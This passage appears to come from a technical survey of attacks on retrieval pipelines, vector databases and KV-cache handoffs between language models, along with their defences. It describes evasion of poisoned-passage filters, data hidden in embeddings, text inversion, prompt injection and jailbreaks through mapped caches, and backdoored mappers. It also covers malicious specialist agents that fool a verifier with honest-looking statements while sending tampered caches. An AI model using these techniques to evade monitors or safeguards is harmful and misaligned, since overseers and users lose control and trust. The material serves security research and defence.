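Many systems also filter the retrieved passages just before the generator reads them. The filter gives each passage a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. Suppose benign passages score 0.1, planted ones score 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. If an attacker rewrites the planted passages so that they score 0.4, the filter blocks none of them, but its AUROC is still 1 because they still score higher than every benign passage.

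In *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (October 2026), Kumar and Sahaym found a less extreme version of this in practice. They padded planted medical passages with shuffled words to match the length of honest documents. A filter they had trained still had an AUROC of 0.953, but at its chosen threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted passages, up from 0% without the padding. Resetting the threshold to block 5% of honest passages would have reduced this to 32%, but an operator who knew only the AUROC would have had no reason to reset it.

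Kumar and Sahaym also found that benchmarks can make detection too easy. The released code of PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack, puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. When they deleted only this question, the retriever still returned 93% of the passages for their target questions, but filters missed more of these passages. The table gives results for the researchers' reimplementations of four published filters, at the thresholds the filters would use in practice.

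| Filter | What it inspects | Missed, with the question | Missed, without it | Honest passages blocked, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | Predictability of the text and similarity to the question | 19% | 76% | 6% |
| DRS | Unusual directions in the document's embedding | 85% | 93% | 16% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Clusters among the retrieved passages | 0% | 7% | 15% |
| RAGDefender | Clusters and shared terms | 5% | 17% | 12% |

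DRS, which inspects document embeddings, performed poorly even before the change. TrustRAG remained effective here, but it blocked 67% of benign passages in a collection of financial documents and missed 83% of the padded medical passages.

Of 21 published evaluations of such defences, at least eight used passages that contained the target question, and five others used passages that were easy to spot by their length or repetition. Twelve of the 21 did not report a false-alarm rate at the threshold they used. The experiments are also limited, because they used only 40 test questions per collection and planted false statements instead of hubs. They do not offer a better filter either, since 97.7% of the planted documents got past the researchers' own filter when an attacker could test up to 500 variations of each document against it.

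## Hidden data in stored embeddings, and text recovered from them

A planted document or a malicious retriever changes what a language model receives from a vector database. Information can also leak out of the database through its stored embeddings. An insider can hide messages in them, and an outsider who obtains them can often recover much of the original text. Yet companies often treat embeddings as meaningless numbers that are safe to back up or hand to a hosting service.

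### Hiding data in embeddings

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) tests how much data an insider could hide in a company's embeddings. The insider is an engineer who can add entries to the vector database and read its backups, but cannot take documents out of the company because security software scans them. That software does not inspect vectors, so the engineer hides the data in them and an accomplice extracts it from a copied backup. None of the seven database products and libraries Wanger surveyed checks the content of vectors by default.

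The attack requires a lot of access. Someone who can read every vector could export the database instead, although Wanger argues that a bulk transfer is more likely to set off an alarm and leaves clearer evidence. The engineer must also be able to read the secret before hiding it. To extract the data, the accomplice needs both the original and the altered vectors, which is realistic mainly when the engineer and accomplice supplied the documents themselves.

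Most of the methods make a small change to a finished embedding. They add noise whose values encode the data, multiply the vector by a chosen factor, add the same offset to every vector, or rotate the vector. Another method leaves the vectors unchanged and spreads pieces of a document across several embedding models and databases.

Rotation has a capacity that is easy to calculate. The method groups a vector's d numbers into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns it through an angle that stands for b bits. With b = 2 there are four possible angles, and a quarter turn, which changes (3, 1) into (−1, 3), might stand for the bits 01. One vector can therefore hold at most

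⌊d/2⌋ × b bits,

where the brackets mean rounding down. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produces vectors of 3,072 numbers, or 1,536 pairs. At one bit per pair, that is 1,536 bits, or 192 bytes. At ten bits per pair, which takes 1,024 different angles, it is 1,920 bytes.

Using the full capacity would ruin the search. If the attacker rotates K pairs by random angles, the cosine similarity between the altered vector and the original is about 1 − 2K/d, which falls to 0 when K reaches 1,536. Wanger treats 0.7 as a rough minimum for useful search. By this formula, an attacker could rotate about 460 pairs before reaching that minimum and hide 576 bytes at ten bits per pair. The paper estimates 290 bytes, but its measurements fit the higher figure.

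Small changes to the vectors hardly affect the search. Wanger had a language model write 204 paraphrased questions about 68 passages. The right passage came first for 83% of the questions, both with the original vectors and after a slight rotation. Moderate noise lowered this to 80%, and an offset lowered it to 75%.

### What simple detectors caught

Wanger tried two standard anomaly detectors. An Isolation Forest looks for points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, and a One-Class SVM draws a boundary around normal examples. Wanger trained both on 27 clean vectors, then used them to score 41 others and altered copies of those 41.

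Wanger reports the results as AUC, another name for the AUROC used for backdoored adapters. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two clean vectors have suspicion scores of 1 and 3 and two altered ones have scores of 2 and 4, the altered vector scores higher in three of the four clean-altered pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

Both detectors had an AUC of 1.00 for the offset and for strong noise. For moderate noise, the One-Class SVM also had an AUC of 1.00, but the Isolation Forest had an AUC of 0.86. At a threshold that flagged 1% of clean vectors, the Isolation Forest caught only 39% of those altered with moderate noise.

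Neither detector caught slight rotations better than chance (AUC 0.50), because the altered vectors were almost identical to the originals, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 to three decimal places. Applying the same rotation to every vector also preserves their lengths and pairwise similarities. Even large rotations went undetected on artificial vectors scattered evenly in all directions. Real embeddings, however, occupy only part of the space, and a large rotation moves them outside that part.

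Detection therefore improved as the rotations carried more data. The table shows results for text-embedding-3-large at ten bits per pair, where the limit is 1,920 bytes.

| Hidden data per vector | Pairs rotated | Similarity to original | AUC, Isolation Forest | AUC, One-Class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 52 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 256 bytes | 205 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 512 bytes | 410 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
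| 1,920 bytes | 1,536 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The decoder recovered the hidden data without error in every row. At 64 bytes per vector, where the detectors did little better than guessing, 100,000 vectors could carry 6.4 megabytes. The slight rotations that escaped detection completely would carry less data, but Wanger did not measure how much.

A larger test used 16,763 medical passages and a different embedding model, with 6,705 clean vectors for training. The One-Class SVM reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.92 with 64 bytes hidden and at least 0.99 with 128. Wanger credits the larger training set for the improvement, but a change in the share of rotated pairs could alone explain much of it. These vectors have only 768 numbers, so hiding 64 bytes meant rotating 14% of the pairs, up from 3% in the smaller test.

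An attacker who knows the detector can evade it. In a test with vectors of 128 numbers, Wanger adjusted each vector against the One-Class SVM until the AUC fell to 0, meaning the detector rated every altered vector as more normal than every clean one. The altered vectors kept a similarity of 0.999 to the originals. The changes carried no hidden data, so it is unknown whether an attacker could hide data in the vectors and still evade the detector.

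Wanger also develops VectorPin, a signature scheme that the same paper presents as the remedy, and so has an interest in showing that detectors are not enough. The paper does report results that favour detectors, including the high scores for large payloads.

### Recovering text from its embedding

Someone who can copy a vector database may not need to hide anything in it, because ordinary embeddings already reveal a great deal. Embedding inversion is the recovery of a text, or facts about it, from its embedding. Given a stolen embedding e and the encoder φ that produced it, the attacker looks for

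x̂ = the text x that maximizes cos(φ(x), e).

There are too many possible texts to try them all. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) made the search practical with a method called vec2text. One model makes a first guess from the target embedding, and the attacker embeds this guess with φ. A second model then takes the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a better guess. Repeating this step up to 50 times, while keeping several candidates at each round, produced the best results.

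With the open encoder GTR-base, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. Its first guess was never exactly right, and 50 rounds of correction with a single candidate recovered 41%. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, exact recovery fell from 61% for web passages of about 32 tokens to 8% for passages averaging 81 tokens.

An inexact reconstruction can still reveal private facts. The researchers embedded the openings of hospital notes in which invented names replaced the patients' real ones. They recovered only 26% of these texts exactly, but 89% of the full names.

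*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) largely reproduced the main results and confirmed that performance depends on length. It also recovered some passwords from a leaked collection, even though a password has little meaning for an embedding to represent.

In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes applied vec2text to two commercial encoders in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, with one candidate and at most five rounds. The table shows how many texts they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

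| Encoder | Health-related prompts | General prompts | Wikipedia | Short pieces of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% | 14.4% | 9.8% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% | 9.0% | 6.0% |

The lower figures reflect a smaller search and different texts. They do not mean that newer encoders are safer than those of 2023, since GTR-base did worst here. The health-related prompts may have been easy to recover because many use stock phrasing, as in questions about symptoms. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often a language model would guess such a prompt without the embedding, and their results for prompts do not carry over to medical records.

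### Inversion without a model for each encoder

Vec2text needs a new pair of models trained for each encoder. In the 2023 study, this meant embedding about five million passages and training for up to two days on four graphics processors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, an attack that removes this requirement. An ordinary language model proposes next words, and the attack keeps the partial sentences whose embeddings are closest to the target. A correction model, which needs training only once, then combines several attempts into one. It was trained on reconstructions from just one encoder but improved the results on three others.

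ZSinvert gives up exactness for generality. Its reconstructions of 32-token web passages had word-overlap F1 scores of 50 to 60 out of 100. For e-mails from the energy company Enron, GPT-4 classified 82 to 92% of the reconstructions as leaking information, a lenient standard because revealing anything about the e-mail counted. Still, one garbled reconstruction kept the county named in the subject line and the news that a picture was making money.

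ZSinvert also works on embeddings with added random noise, a defence that worked against vec2text. Morris and colleagues found that a little noise cut vec2text's reconstruction score to 13% of its original level, while search quality fell by only 2%. When Zhang and colleagues added noise of 0.01 to each number in the embeddings, ZSinvert's F1 scores stayed between about 50 and 60. Noise ten times stronger reduced the scores but made the embeddings useless for search. Seputis and Langerak report that storing embeddings at lower precision protects against vec2text without harming search, but the ZSinvert results show that success against vec2text is not enough to recommend a defence. Multiplying all embeddings by a secret number is an even weaker defence. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo it by rescaling each vector to length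 1.

All of these attacks query the encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares reconstruction attacks, including the newer ALGEN and Zero2Text, and concludes that each needs access to the embedding model or leaked text-embedding pairs. An owner might therefore hope to protect a database by keeping its encoder secret.

### Translating between embedding spaces

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) showed that keeping an encoder secret does not reliably protect the embeddings it produces. Its method, vec2vec, translates embeddings from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one without any pairs of embeddings of the same text. The attacker needs many stolen vectors, access to a different encoder, and a general idea of the hidden texts, such as that they are in English.

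Vec2vec trains two translators, F₁ from the unknown space to the known one and F₂ back again. The training penalizes translations that a separate network can distinguish from real embeddings. It also requires that

F₂(F₁(u)) ≈ u

for each stolen vector u, and that translated vectors keep their similarities to one another. These conditions can be enough because different encoders arrange texts in much the same way. If two e-mails about invoices lie close together in one space and far from a recipe, the same is usually true in another.

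To test the translations, the researchers looked for the correct match among 8,192 embeddings. When the encoders were built on different base models and the texts came from the same source as the training data, the translated vector was closest to the correct one in 82 to 100% of cases. For hospital records, the rate ranged from 1 to 60%. Encoders built on the same base model did better, but their spaces were often so similar that they needed no translation.

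Running ZSinvert on the translated vectors extracted some information from as many as 80% of 50 Enron e-mails, though only for the best pairs of encoders and again according to an AI judge. A small database from an unknown encoder is much harder to attack this way. For one pair, the match rate was 92% with a million stolen vectors, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

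*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the neural translators with a single matrix that is close to a rotation. The method groups the vectors in each space into clusters, matches clusters across the two spaces by how they relate to the other clusters in their own space, and then refines the matrix. It performed as well as vec2vec or better, using about 60,000 vectors and no GPU. Gupta and colleagues' proof that an attack on one network's vectors fails on another assumes that the attacker does not know the rotation between them. But for text encoders, at least, an attacker can estimate that rotation from a large enough collection of vectors.

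### Secret rotations as access control

Some proposed systems use rotations to protect a shared database. Each group of users has a secret rotation R, which a trusted server applies to the group's documents and questions. Since

(Rq) · (Rd) = q · d,

a question q matches documents d from its own group as well as before. Documents from another group have a different rotation and look unrelated.

In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested three mechanisms of this general kind and a combination of two of them. In a database shared by nine groups, an unprotected search returned at least one forbidden passage for every question, and 86% of all returned passages were forbidden. With any of the mechanisms, the search returned no forbidden passages.

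An attacker who had some of the original embeddings together with their protected versions could easily recover the others. In two dimensions, two such pairs are enough. If (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and (0, 1) becomes (−1, 0), the rotation is a quarter turn, so a stored vector of (−0.6, 0.8) must have been (0.8, 0.6). With 200 to 400 pairs, Nouyep and colleagues reproduced at least 80% of the original top-ten results for real encoders with 384 to 1,024 numbers per vector. Longer vectors gave no clear extra protection, because most of the variation in embeddings lies in relatively few directions. An attacker could then use an ordinary inversion attack on the recovered embeddings, although Nouyep and colleagues did not test this.

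With more pairs, the attacker could forge questions that retrieved another group's documents. For mechanisms that gave each group its own secret transformation, this took 500 pairs with the shortest vectors and 1,200 to 1,800 with the longest. One mechanism used the same rotation for everyone and added a different value for each group. An attacker could learn that rotation from 200 to 300 of their own group's pairs, and then needed only one pair from the target group.

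These attacks assume that a legitimate user colludes with the database provider to obtain the pairs, and forgery also requires a way to bypass the trusted server when submitting vectors. The provider can find out which documents belong together without a colluding user, since a standard clustering method sorted the protected vectors by group almost perfectly without any keys or pairs. Unprotected vectors did not reveal the groups at all.

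### Reading text from visual tokens

Visual tokens can leak too, because operators may cache them, log them or send them between machines. Zhou, Wu and Jiang (2026), in *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, tested whether an attacker who obtains them can read text in the original picture. They made document pages containing random five-character access codes and trained a decoder to turn each page's visual tokens back into an image. A second model then tried to read the code from that image. Neither the decoder nor the second model had seen any of the test codes before.

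The results depended on whether the model had a vision encoder. Gemma 4 and Fuyu have none and convert image patches almost directly into vectors for the language model.

| Model | Vision encoder | Codes read, smaller test | Codes read, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | No | 21 of 24 | 42 of 48 |
| Fuyu | No | 22 of 24 | 46 of 48 |
| Qwen3-VL | Yes | 0 of 24 | 0 of 48 |
| InternVL | Yes | 0 of 24 | 0 of 48 |
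| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | not tested | 0 of 48 |

For the models with an encoder, the attack usually found where the code was but could not read it. Their tokens are still not safe to share, because an attacker could feed stolen tokens to a copy of the public language model and ask what text the picture contains. Zhou and colleagues did not try this, but it would probably work if the model can normally read the text in a picture.

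In experiments on Gemma 4, the researchers averaged neighbouring tokens, which left a quarter of the original positions, and could no longer read any codes. When they instead kept every position and reduced the total size by a similar amount by storing fewer numbers per token, they could still read 16 of 24 codes. A code becomes unreadable when too few tokens lie across each character, however many numbers each token contains.

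Noise and lower precision did little to protect the codes. Once retrained on the altered tokens, the attack still recovered 18 of the 24 codes with added noise and 19 with each number reduced to three bits. Averaging neighbouring tokens works better, but it would presumably also make small print harder for the model to read. The first layer's entries in the KV cache also preserved the outlines of the picture.

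### Inversion as a check on stored vectors

Auditors can also use inversion to turn a stored vector back into words and compare them with the passage it is supposed to represent. If the passage describes a refund policy and the reconstruction is about something else, someone may have replaced the vector. This check could expose the vectors that the Black-Hole Attack plants with unrelated text attached. Recomputing the passage's embedding would reveal the same mismatch, but inversion also shows what the suspicious vector represents.

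Comparing a passage with the text reconstructed from its embedding would miss most of the data hidden by VectorSmuggle. ZSinvert recovered text about as well after noise of 0.01 was added to the embeddings. For a vector of 768 numbers and length 1, that much noise lowers the similarity to the original to about 0.96. A rotation that hides 64 bytes in a longer vector changes it less, leaving a similarity of 0.98, so the reconstruction would probably still match the passage.

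The comparison would also be unreliable for details. Text reconstructed from untampered vectors often contains wrong names and numbers, especially in long passages, so an auditor could not tell whether a mismatched dose or account number came from tampering or from an inversion error.

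## Key-value caches passed between language models

An auditor can compare a stored embedding with its passage because one vector represents one text. A key-value (KV) cache is harder to check because it holds separate vectors for every token at every layer, and the model that receives it answers from those vectors without reading the text. Researchers have recently built translators that let one model use a cache computed by another. A November 2026 security study found that such a transfer can remove much of the receiving model's protection against prompt injection.

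### Why systems pass caches instead of text

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes an answer, and stores the resulting keys and values. This stage, called prefill, takes more computation for longer prompts and larger models. A second model that takes over from the first has to repeat it. This happens when a smaller model passes a hard question to a larger one, when a user switches models in the middle of a conversation, or when an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) delegates part of its task to another model.

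After prefill, the model's only source of information about the prompt is the stored keys and values, so a system that can supply suitable ones from elsewhere can skip prefill.

Agents could send each other written summaries instead of caches, but summaries take time to write and leave things out. *Swarm Telepathy* (Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries with compressed caches of the same length in tokens. On seven datasets, the caches gave 40% higher accuracy on average and took about a quarter of the time.

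### How a mapper translates a cache

A language model can make little use of another model's keys and values directly, for the same reason that soft prompts rarely transfer between models. The source model therefore computes a cache from the text, a learned component called a mapper converts it to the target model's format, and the target model answers from the converted cache instead of computing its own.

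Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, found that a simple linear mapper often works between models of different sizes in the same family. They ran both models on 500 web passages of 1,024 tokens. For each attention head in the target, they then chose the matrix W and the vector b that minimize

Σ ‖y − (Wx + b)‖² + λ‖W‖².

Here y is the key the target computed for a token, x concatenates the keys the source computed for the same token in several of its layers, and λ is a small constant that keeps the solution stable. They fitted the values the same way. Because models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, the mapper undoes the source's rotation before mapping the key and applies the target's rotation afterwards. Fitting took at most an hour and a half on a machine with eight GPUs.

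On four of six pairs of models, the receiving model kept 73 to 98% of its normal accuracy on average, and the transfer was 2.7 to 25 times faster than a new prefill. Accuracy fell much further on some tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B passed its cache to the 70B version, the larger model kept 94% of its score on choosing plausible continuations but only 18% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the other two pairs, both from the Ministral family, the receiving model kept only 42 to 44% of its accuracy overall. A later replication traced the loss in one of these pairs to how the mapper handled positions, and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

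Alabdulkareem and colleagues' mapper, SwaT, also works between model families, which split text into tokens differently. It is a small transformer that matches the two models' tokens by their position in the text, and it trains in less than a day on one GPU. According to their comparison, the two earlier methods that worked across families still required the target to process the text. SwaT can also give the target abilities it lacks. For example, a text-only target answered questions about images when the source could process them. This kind of transfer may also pass the source's faults to the target.

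### What production systems do today

Most systems in commercial use move caches between copies of the same model. NVIDIA's *Introduction to KV Cache Transmission* describes a setup in which one machine processes the context and sends the cache to another, which generates the answer. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes how vLLM moves caches from a graphics processor whose memory is full to ordinary memory, disks or other machines, and reloads them when a later request needs them. If nobody tampers with the cache, the receiving copy gets what it would have computed itself, so its safety training should work as usual.

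Sharing a cache within one model still carries risks. *KVShareArena* (2026) notes that the reader of a cache cannot easily verify it, and that a fast response can reveal that another user has already sent the same text. Some systems save more work by storing the cache of a passage and reusing it when the passage follows different text. *HijackKV* (2026) reports that an attacker can exploit this reuse even when the system recomputes some of the tokens. The stored vectors also contain traces of the text that originally came before the passage. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) put a family name in front of a passage and cached only the passage, and the model sometimes repeated the name when it reused the cache.

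Mappers between different models are mostly research prototypes, although a few companies had begun to offer them as a hosted service by November 2026.

### Specialists who send a statement and a hidden cache

The first attacks on caches passed between agents used several copies of one model. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a team of four agents with and without a malicious text prompt, calculated how the prompt changed the agents' internal vectors, and then added that change to a run without the prompt. On a multiple-choice science test, the team's accuracy fell from 91% to between 40 and 56% when the researchers altered one agent's internal state, and to between 0 and 7% when they altered a cache on its way to the next agent. Random guessing would score higher than 7%, so the altered caches must have steered the team away from correct answers. On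 a programming test, altering a cache was not consistently more damaging than altering an agent's internal state. The reported results are for the most damaging setting found for each attack, and the attacker needed access to the system's internals.

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, June 2026) studies a system in which several specialists each receive part of the evidence for a question. Each specialist sends a coordinator its full KV cache, along with a short text statement that auditors can read. The coordinator combines the caches to answer the question. A verifier can read the statements and exclude a specialist whose statement looks wrong.

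The system answered 22 of 65 questions exactly right (an exact-match score of 0.338), compared with 15 (0.231) when the coordinator received only the statements. This difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.015 to +0.231, p = 0.14), but tests with a larger model and with more questions support the gain. A model twice the size scored 0.415 with caches and 0.262 without on the same questions (p = 0.03), and the original model scored 0.450 with caches and 0.244 without on 7,405 questions from HotPotQA. The caches took up about 279 megabytes per question.

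Brito and Baquero then made one specialist malicious. In these runs, the coordinator scored 0.323 without an attack and 0.077 (5 correct answers out of 65) when the attacker optimized part of the specialist's cache to make the correct answer less likely. This attacker knew the coordinator's weights, computed a new change for every question and used the answer key. Changes computed for one question did much less damage when applied to another, leaving a score of 0.246, and a single change used for all questions did no damage.

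Cruder attacks needed no knowledge of the weights. Replacing part of the cache with random numbers, or multiplying it by eight, reduced the score to zero. A check on the size of the vectors caught these attacks but missed the optimized attack. A specialist that sent false text did less harm, with a score of 0.231, although the coordinator chose the answer that text supported for 27 of the 65 questions.

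The verifier misses changes to the cache because it never examines the cache. A malicious specialist can write an honest and plausible statement, and nothing ensures that the statement matches the vectors sent with it. With the verifier on, the score under the two crude attacks was only about 0.15. The verifier did poorly even against specialists that lied in text, catching 33 of 65 while rejecting 89 of 188 honest ones.

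### Prompt injections through a mapped cache

The November study, *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026), examines what happens when a different model computes the cache and no one tampers with it. The researchers call their framework CHASM. They tested three model families (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Ministral 3) with four types of mapper, including Heo's linear one and SwaT. They fitted each mapper once on web text, the usual choice, and once on chat conversations, for a total of 24 settings.

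In the prompt-injection scenario, a main agent asks a cheaper subagent to read a web page or an e-mail. The subagent returns its key-value cache through a mapper, and the main agent answers without processing the original text. The main agent was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to ignore instructions in untrusted material. The injected instruction, a harmless request to print the word "Hacked!", was tested in eight variants across 208 tasks.

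| Model that reads the text | Model that answers | Injections followed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0.4% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mapper fitted on web text | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 26.2–29.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mapper fitted on chats | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 1.9–44.2% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, no mapper | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 31.9% |

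One of the eight mappers gave the highest rate, 44.2%, and six others gave rates above 12%. The remaining mapper's rate of 1.9% is not very reassuring, because with that mapper the model often refused the user's whole request. On a second benchmark, with more varied injections, the rate rose from 2.1% to between 6.7% and 20.1%.

Meta-SecAlign-8B, in the last row of the table, can use the ordinary Llama model's cache directly because it is a fine-tuned version of that model. There was therefore no translation error, and its scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same. It still followed almost as many injections as the model without the defence, so a better mapper would probably not solve the problem.

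### Jailbreaks by the part of the handoff

Baser and colleagues also sent harmful requests through the 24 settings and compared the results with those of the target model reading the same requests directly. An attacker could exploit the input, the source model, the mapper, or the passing of a conversation back and forth between models. The table gives the largest increase in attack success rate and the number of settings with a statistically significant increase.

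| Part exploited | What the attacker does | Largest increase (points) | Settings with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sends a plain harmful request | 24.6 | 13 of 24 |
| Input | Wraps the request in a published jailbreak template | 69.2 | 21 of 24 |
| Repeated handoffs | Makes the system switch models several times | 38.8 | 16 of 24 |
| Source | Replaces the source with a copy that no longer refuses | 45.4 | 24 of 24 |
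| Mapper | Optimizes text using the weights of all three components | 55.0 | 11 of 24 |

The rows use different sets of requests, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The untrusted source is the most consistent threat. It requires no jailbreak text and no knowledge of the mapper, since anyone can download models with their refusals removed. One such copy of Qwen3-14B answered 187 requests that Qwen3-32B refused when it read them directly. After receiving the copy's cache, the larger model answered 123 of them. It still did well on tests of general ability, so a routine quality check would not reveal the substitution.

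The attack on the mapper is the only one that requires the weights of every component. It uses GCG, which searches for effective strings of tokens. Against the target models alone, GCG succeeded on 38 to 65% of requests. Through the SwaT mapper fitted on chats, it succeeded on at least 90% for all three targets. Through some other mappers, it did no better than against the target models alone.

A handoff can make a model refuse more harmful requests. Without an attack, four of the eight Llama mappers had this effect on the target when it always chose the most likely token, but only two of them also did when it sampled its answers at random.

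### Why the defences do not carry over

Baser and colleagues propose that refusals and injection defences depend on internal vectors that the target normally builds itself. Safety training teaches a model to represent a harmful request in a way that leads to a refusal, and the first few words of the answer largely determine whether it refuses. Injection defences similarly teach a model to represent trusted instructions differently from untrusted data. In a handoff, the source builds these representations instead, and the mapper learns only to reproduce ordinary text accurately. The target's safety training remains in its weights, but most of those weights never process the prompt.

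The test without a mapper is good evidence for this account of injection defences. For refusals, the researchers measured how far the target's internal vector at the end of the prompt pointed in the refusal direction, on a scale where harmless prompts average 0 and harmful ones average 1. On harmful requests, the targets scored about 0.7 when they read the text themselves but only 0.2 to 0.4 with a cache from a source that no longer refuses, so the mapper had passed on the source's tendency to comply.

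The results do not fit well with the simpler explanation that mappers damage the target in general, including its refusals. Mappers that reduced the target's accuracy more did not produce larger increases in harmful answers. With the same mapper, a source without refusals also raised the rate of harmful answers by 16 to 48 points more than an ordinary source did. But inheritance from the source cannot fully explain the increase either. In seven settings with an ordinary source, the target answered significantly more harmful requests than the source did, so the translation must add some weakness too.

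### Leaked prompts and backdoored mappers

A mapped cache also reveals the prompt to anyone who can copy the cache. In the target's first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token itself, apart from the rotation for its position. An attacker who has the public target model can compute the first-layer key and value of every token in the vocabulary, then look up the nearest match for each entry in the cache. With one Qwen mapper, this recovered 94.6% of the tokens in 500 invented medical and financial records, including all ten private details in every record. The Llama mappers were less accurate, so the attack recovered names but not most long numbers. Leaving out the first layer would not solve the problem. A mapper that works well has to reproduce vectors that reveal the text in deeper layers too, and trained decoders recovered 51 to 86% of tokens from those layers of the Qwen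 caches.

Like a connector, the mapper can carry a backdoor. A linear mapper depends on its training data only through two sums over the examples, so an attacker who contributes data can add examples that pair a trigger with the cache of a model that doesn't refuse. In one Qwen mapper, the trigger raised the rate of harmful answers from 21% to between 38% and 49% without reducing general ability. Without the trigger, the backdoored mapper produced fewer harmful answers than the clean one (about 14% against 22%), so an auditor comparing the two would probably choose the backdoored one. The strongest backdoors, in SwaT mappers, raised the rate of harmful answers to 96% with the trigger. CacheBridge mappers resisted better because each of their parts uses few inputs and has little capacity to encode a hidden rule. In several cases, the poisoned data also visibly reduced the model's mathematical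 ability.

### HandoffGuard

Baser and colleagues' own defence, HandoffGuard, corrects the cache after the mapper and before the target uses it. For each token and layer, it replaces the keys k and values v with

[k; v] + r · U · GELU(D · [k/‖k‖; v/‖v‖]).

The matrix D reduces the token's keys and values to 64 numbers, GELU applies a standard non-linear function, U expands the result to full size, and r scales it to the token's usual magnitude. The correction is low-rank because it passes through those 64 numbers. It resembles a low-rank adapter, but it changes the cache instead of the model's weights. For the Ministral target, it has about 10 million weights, compared with about a billion in the mapper. On long prompts it takes 4 to 8% as long as a new prefill, so the transfer still saves time.

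The guard was trained to make the target model reproduce the first 32 tokens of the reply it would have given had it read the prompt itself. The training prompts included harmful, harmless and borderline requests, and the caches came from both an ordinary source model and one that no longer refuses. Because the goal was the target's normal reply rather than a refusal, harmless requests should still get an answer. A stricter version of the guard was also trained on source inputs slightly altered to encourage compliance.

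The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each target answered. For the last column, the attacker fine-tuned the source model against the stricter guard.

| Target | Reads the text itself | Untrusted source, no guard | Standard guard | Stricter guard | Stricter guard, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 25.0 | 57.1 | 26.2 | 9.2 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.8 | 60.4 | 23.3 | 16.2 | 87.5 |
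| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 51.7 | 26.7 | 14.6 | 75.0 |

The standard guard brought the rate to roughly normal, with little effect on general ability or on answers to safe questions. The stricter guard refuses too many harmless requests. On Llama, it rejected 14% of a set of safe prompts, twice as many as normal, and 87% of harmless requests phrased as role-play. These tests used the same untrusted source models as the training, so they don't show how the guard would handle an unfamiliar one. A different mapper can also weaken the guard. With CacheBridge on Qwen, the stricter guard reduced the rate only from 55% to 34%, though retraining the guard for that mapper lowered it to about 20%.

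The guard counters prompt injection mainly by refusing requests. The standard version lowered Meta-SecAlign's rate from 29.6% to 10%. The stricter version lowered it to zero but refused 94% of the requests that contained an injection and 18% of clean ones. An innocent user whose web page contains an injection would often get no answer. The guard was trained on harmful requests, so it may treat the word "Hacked!" as another harmful request.

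The adaptive attacker needs both the guard's weights and control of the source, and succeeded after 300 training steps. Sources fine-tuned the same way but without the guard succeeded against it only 9 to 12% of the time on the two pairs tested. The adaptive attack also left the target's refusal measure at its normal level of 0.7 to 0.8. The target still registered the request as harmful, but the cache made it begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is" and continue from there. Schwinn and colleagues exploited the same weakness with soft prompts trained to produce the opening of a compliant answer. An operator who relies on HandoffGuard therefore has to keep its weights secret and still needs to know who runs the source model.

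Two other defences did less against an untrusted source. Adding examples of refusals to one Qwen mapper's training data lowered the rate of harmful answers from 52% to about 32%, still 12 points above normal. VReparo, a published method that moves the transferred values closer to the target's own, undid most of the effect of a role-play template in one setting. With an untrusted source, however, the rate of harmful answers on Qwen was still as high as 56%.

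### LCGuard

HandoffGuard protects the receiver from a bad cache, but it does nothing for a sender whose cache someone copies on the way. Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, address that problem with a transformation that the sender applies before it shares the cache. They train it against an adversary, a second network that tries to reconstruct the sender's private information from what it receives. The adversary learns to reduce its reconstruction error, L_rec, while the transformation learns to minimize

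L_task − β · L_rec.

L_task is the error on the agents' actual task, and β sets how much usefulness the system may give up for privacy.

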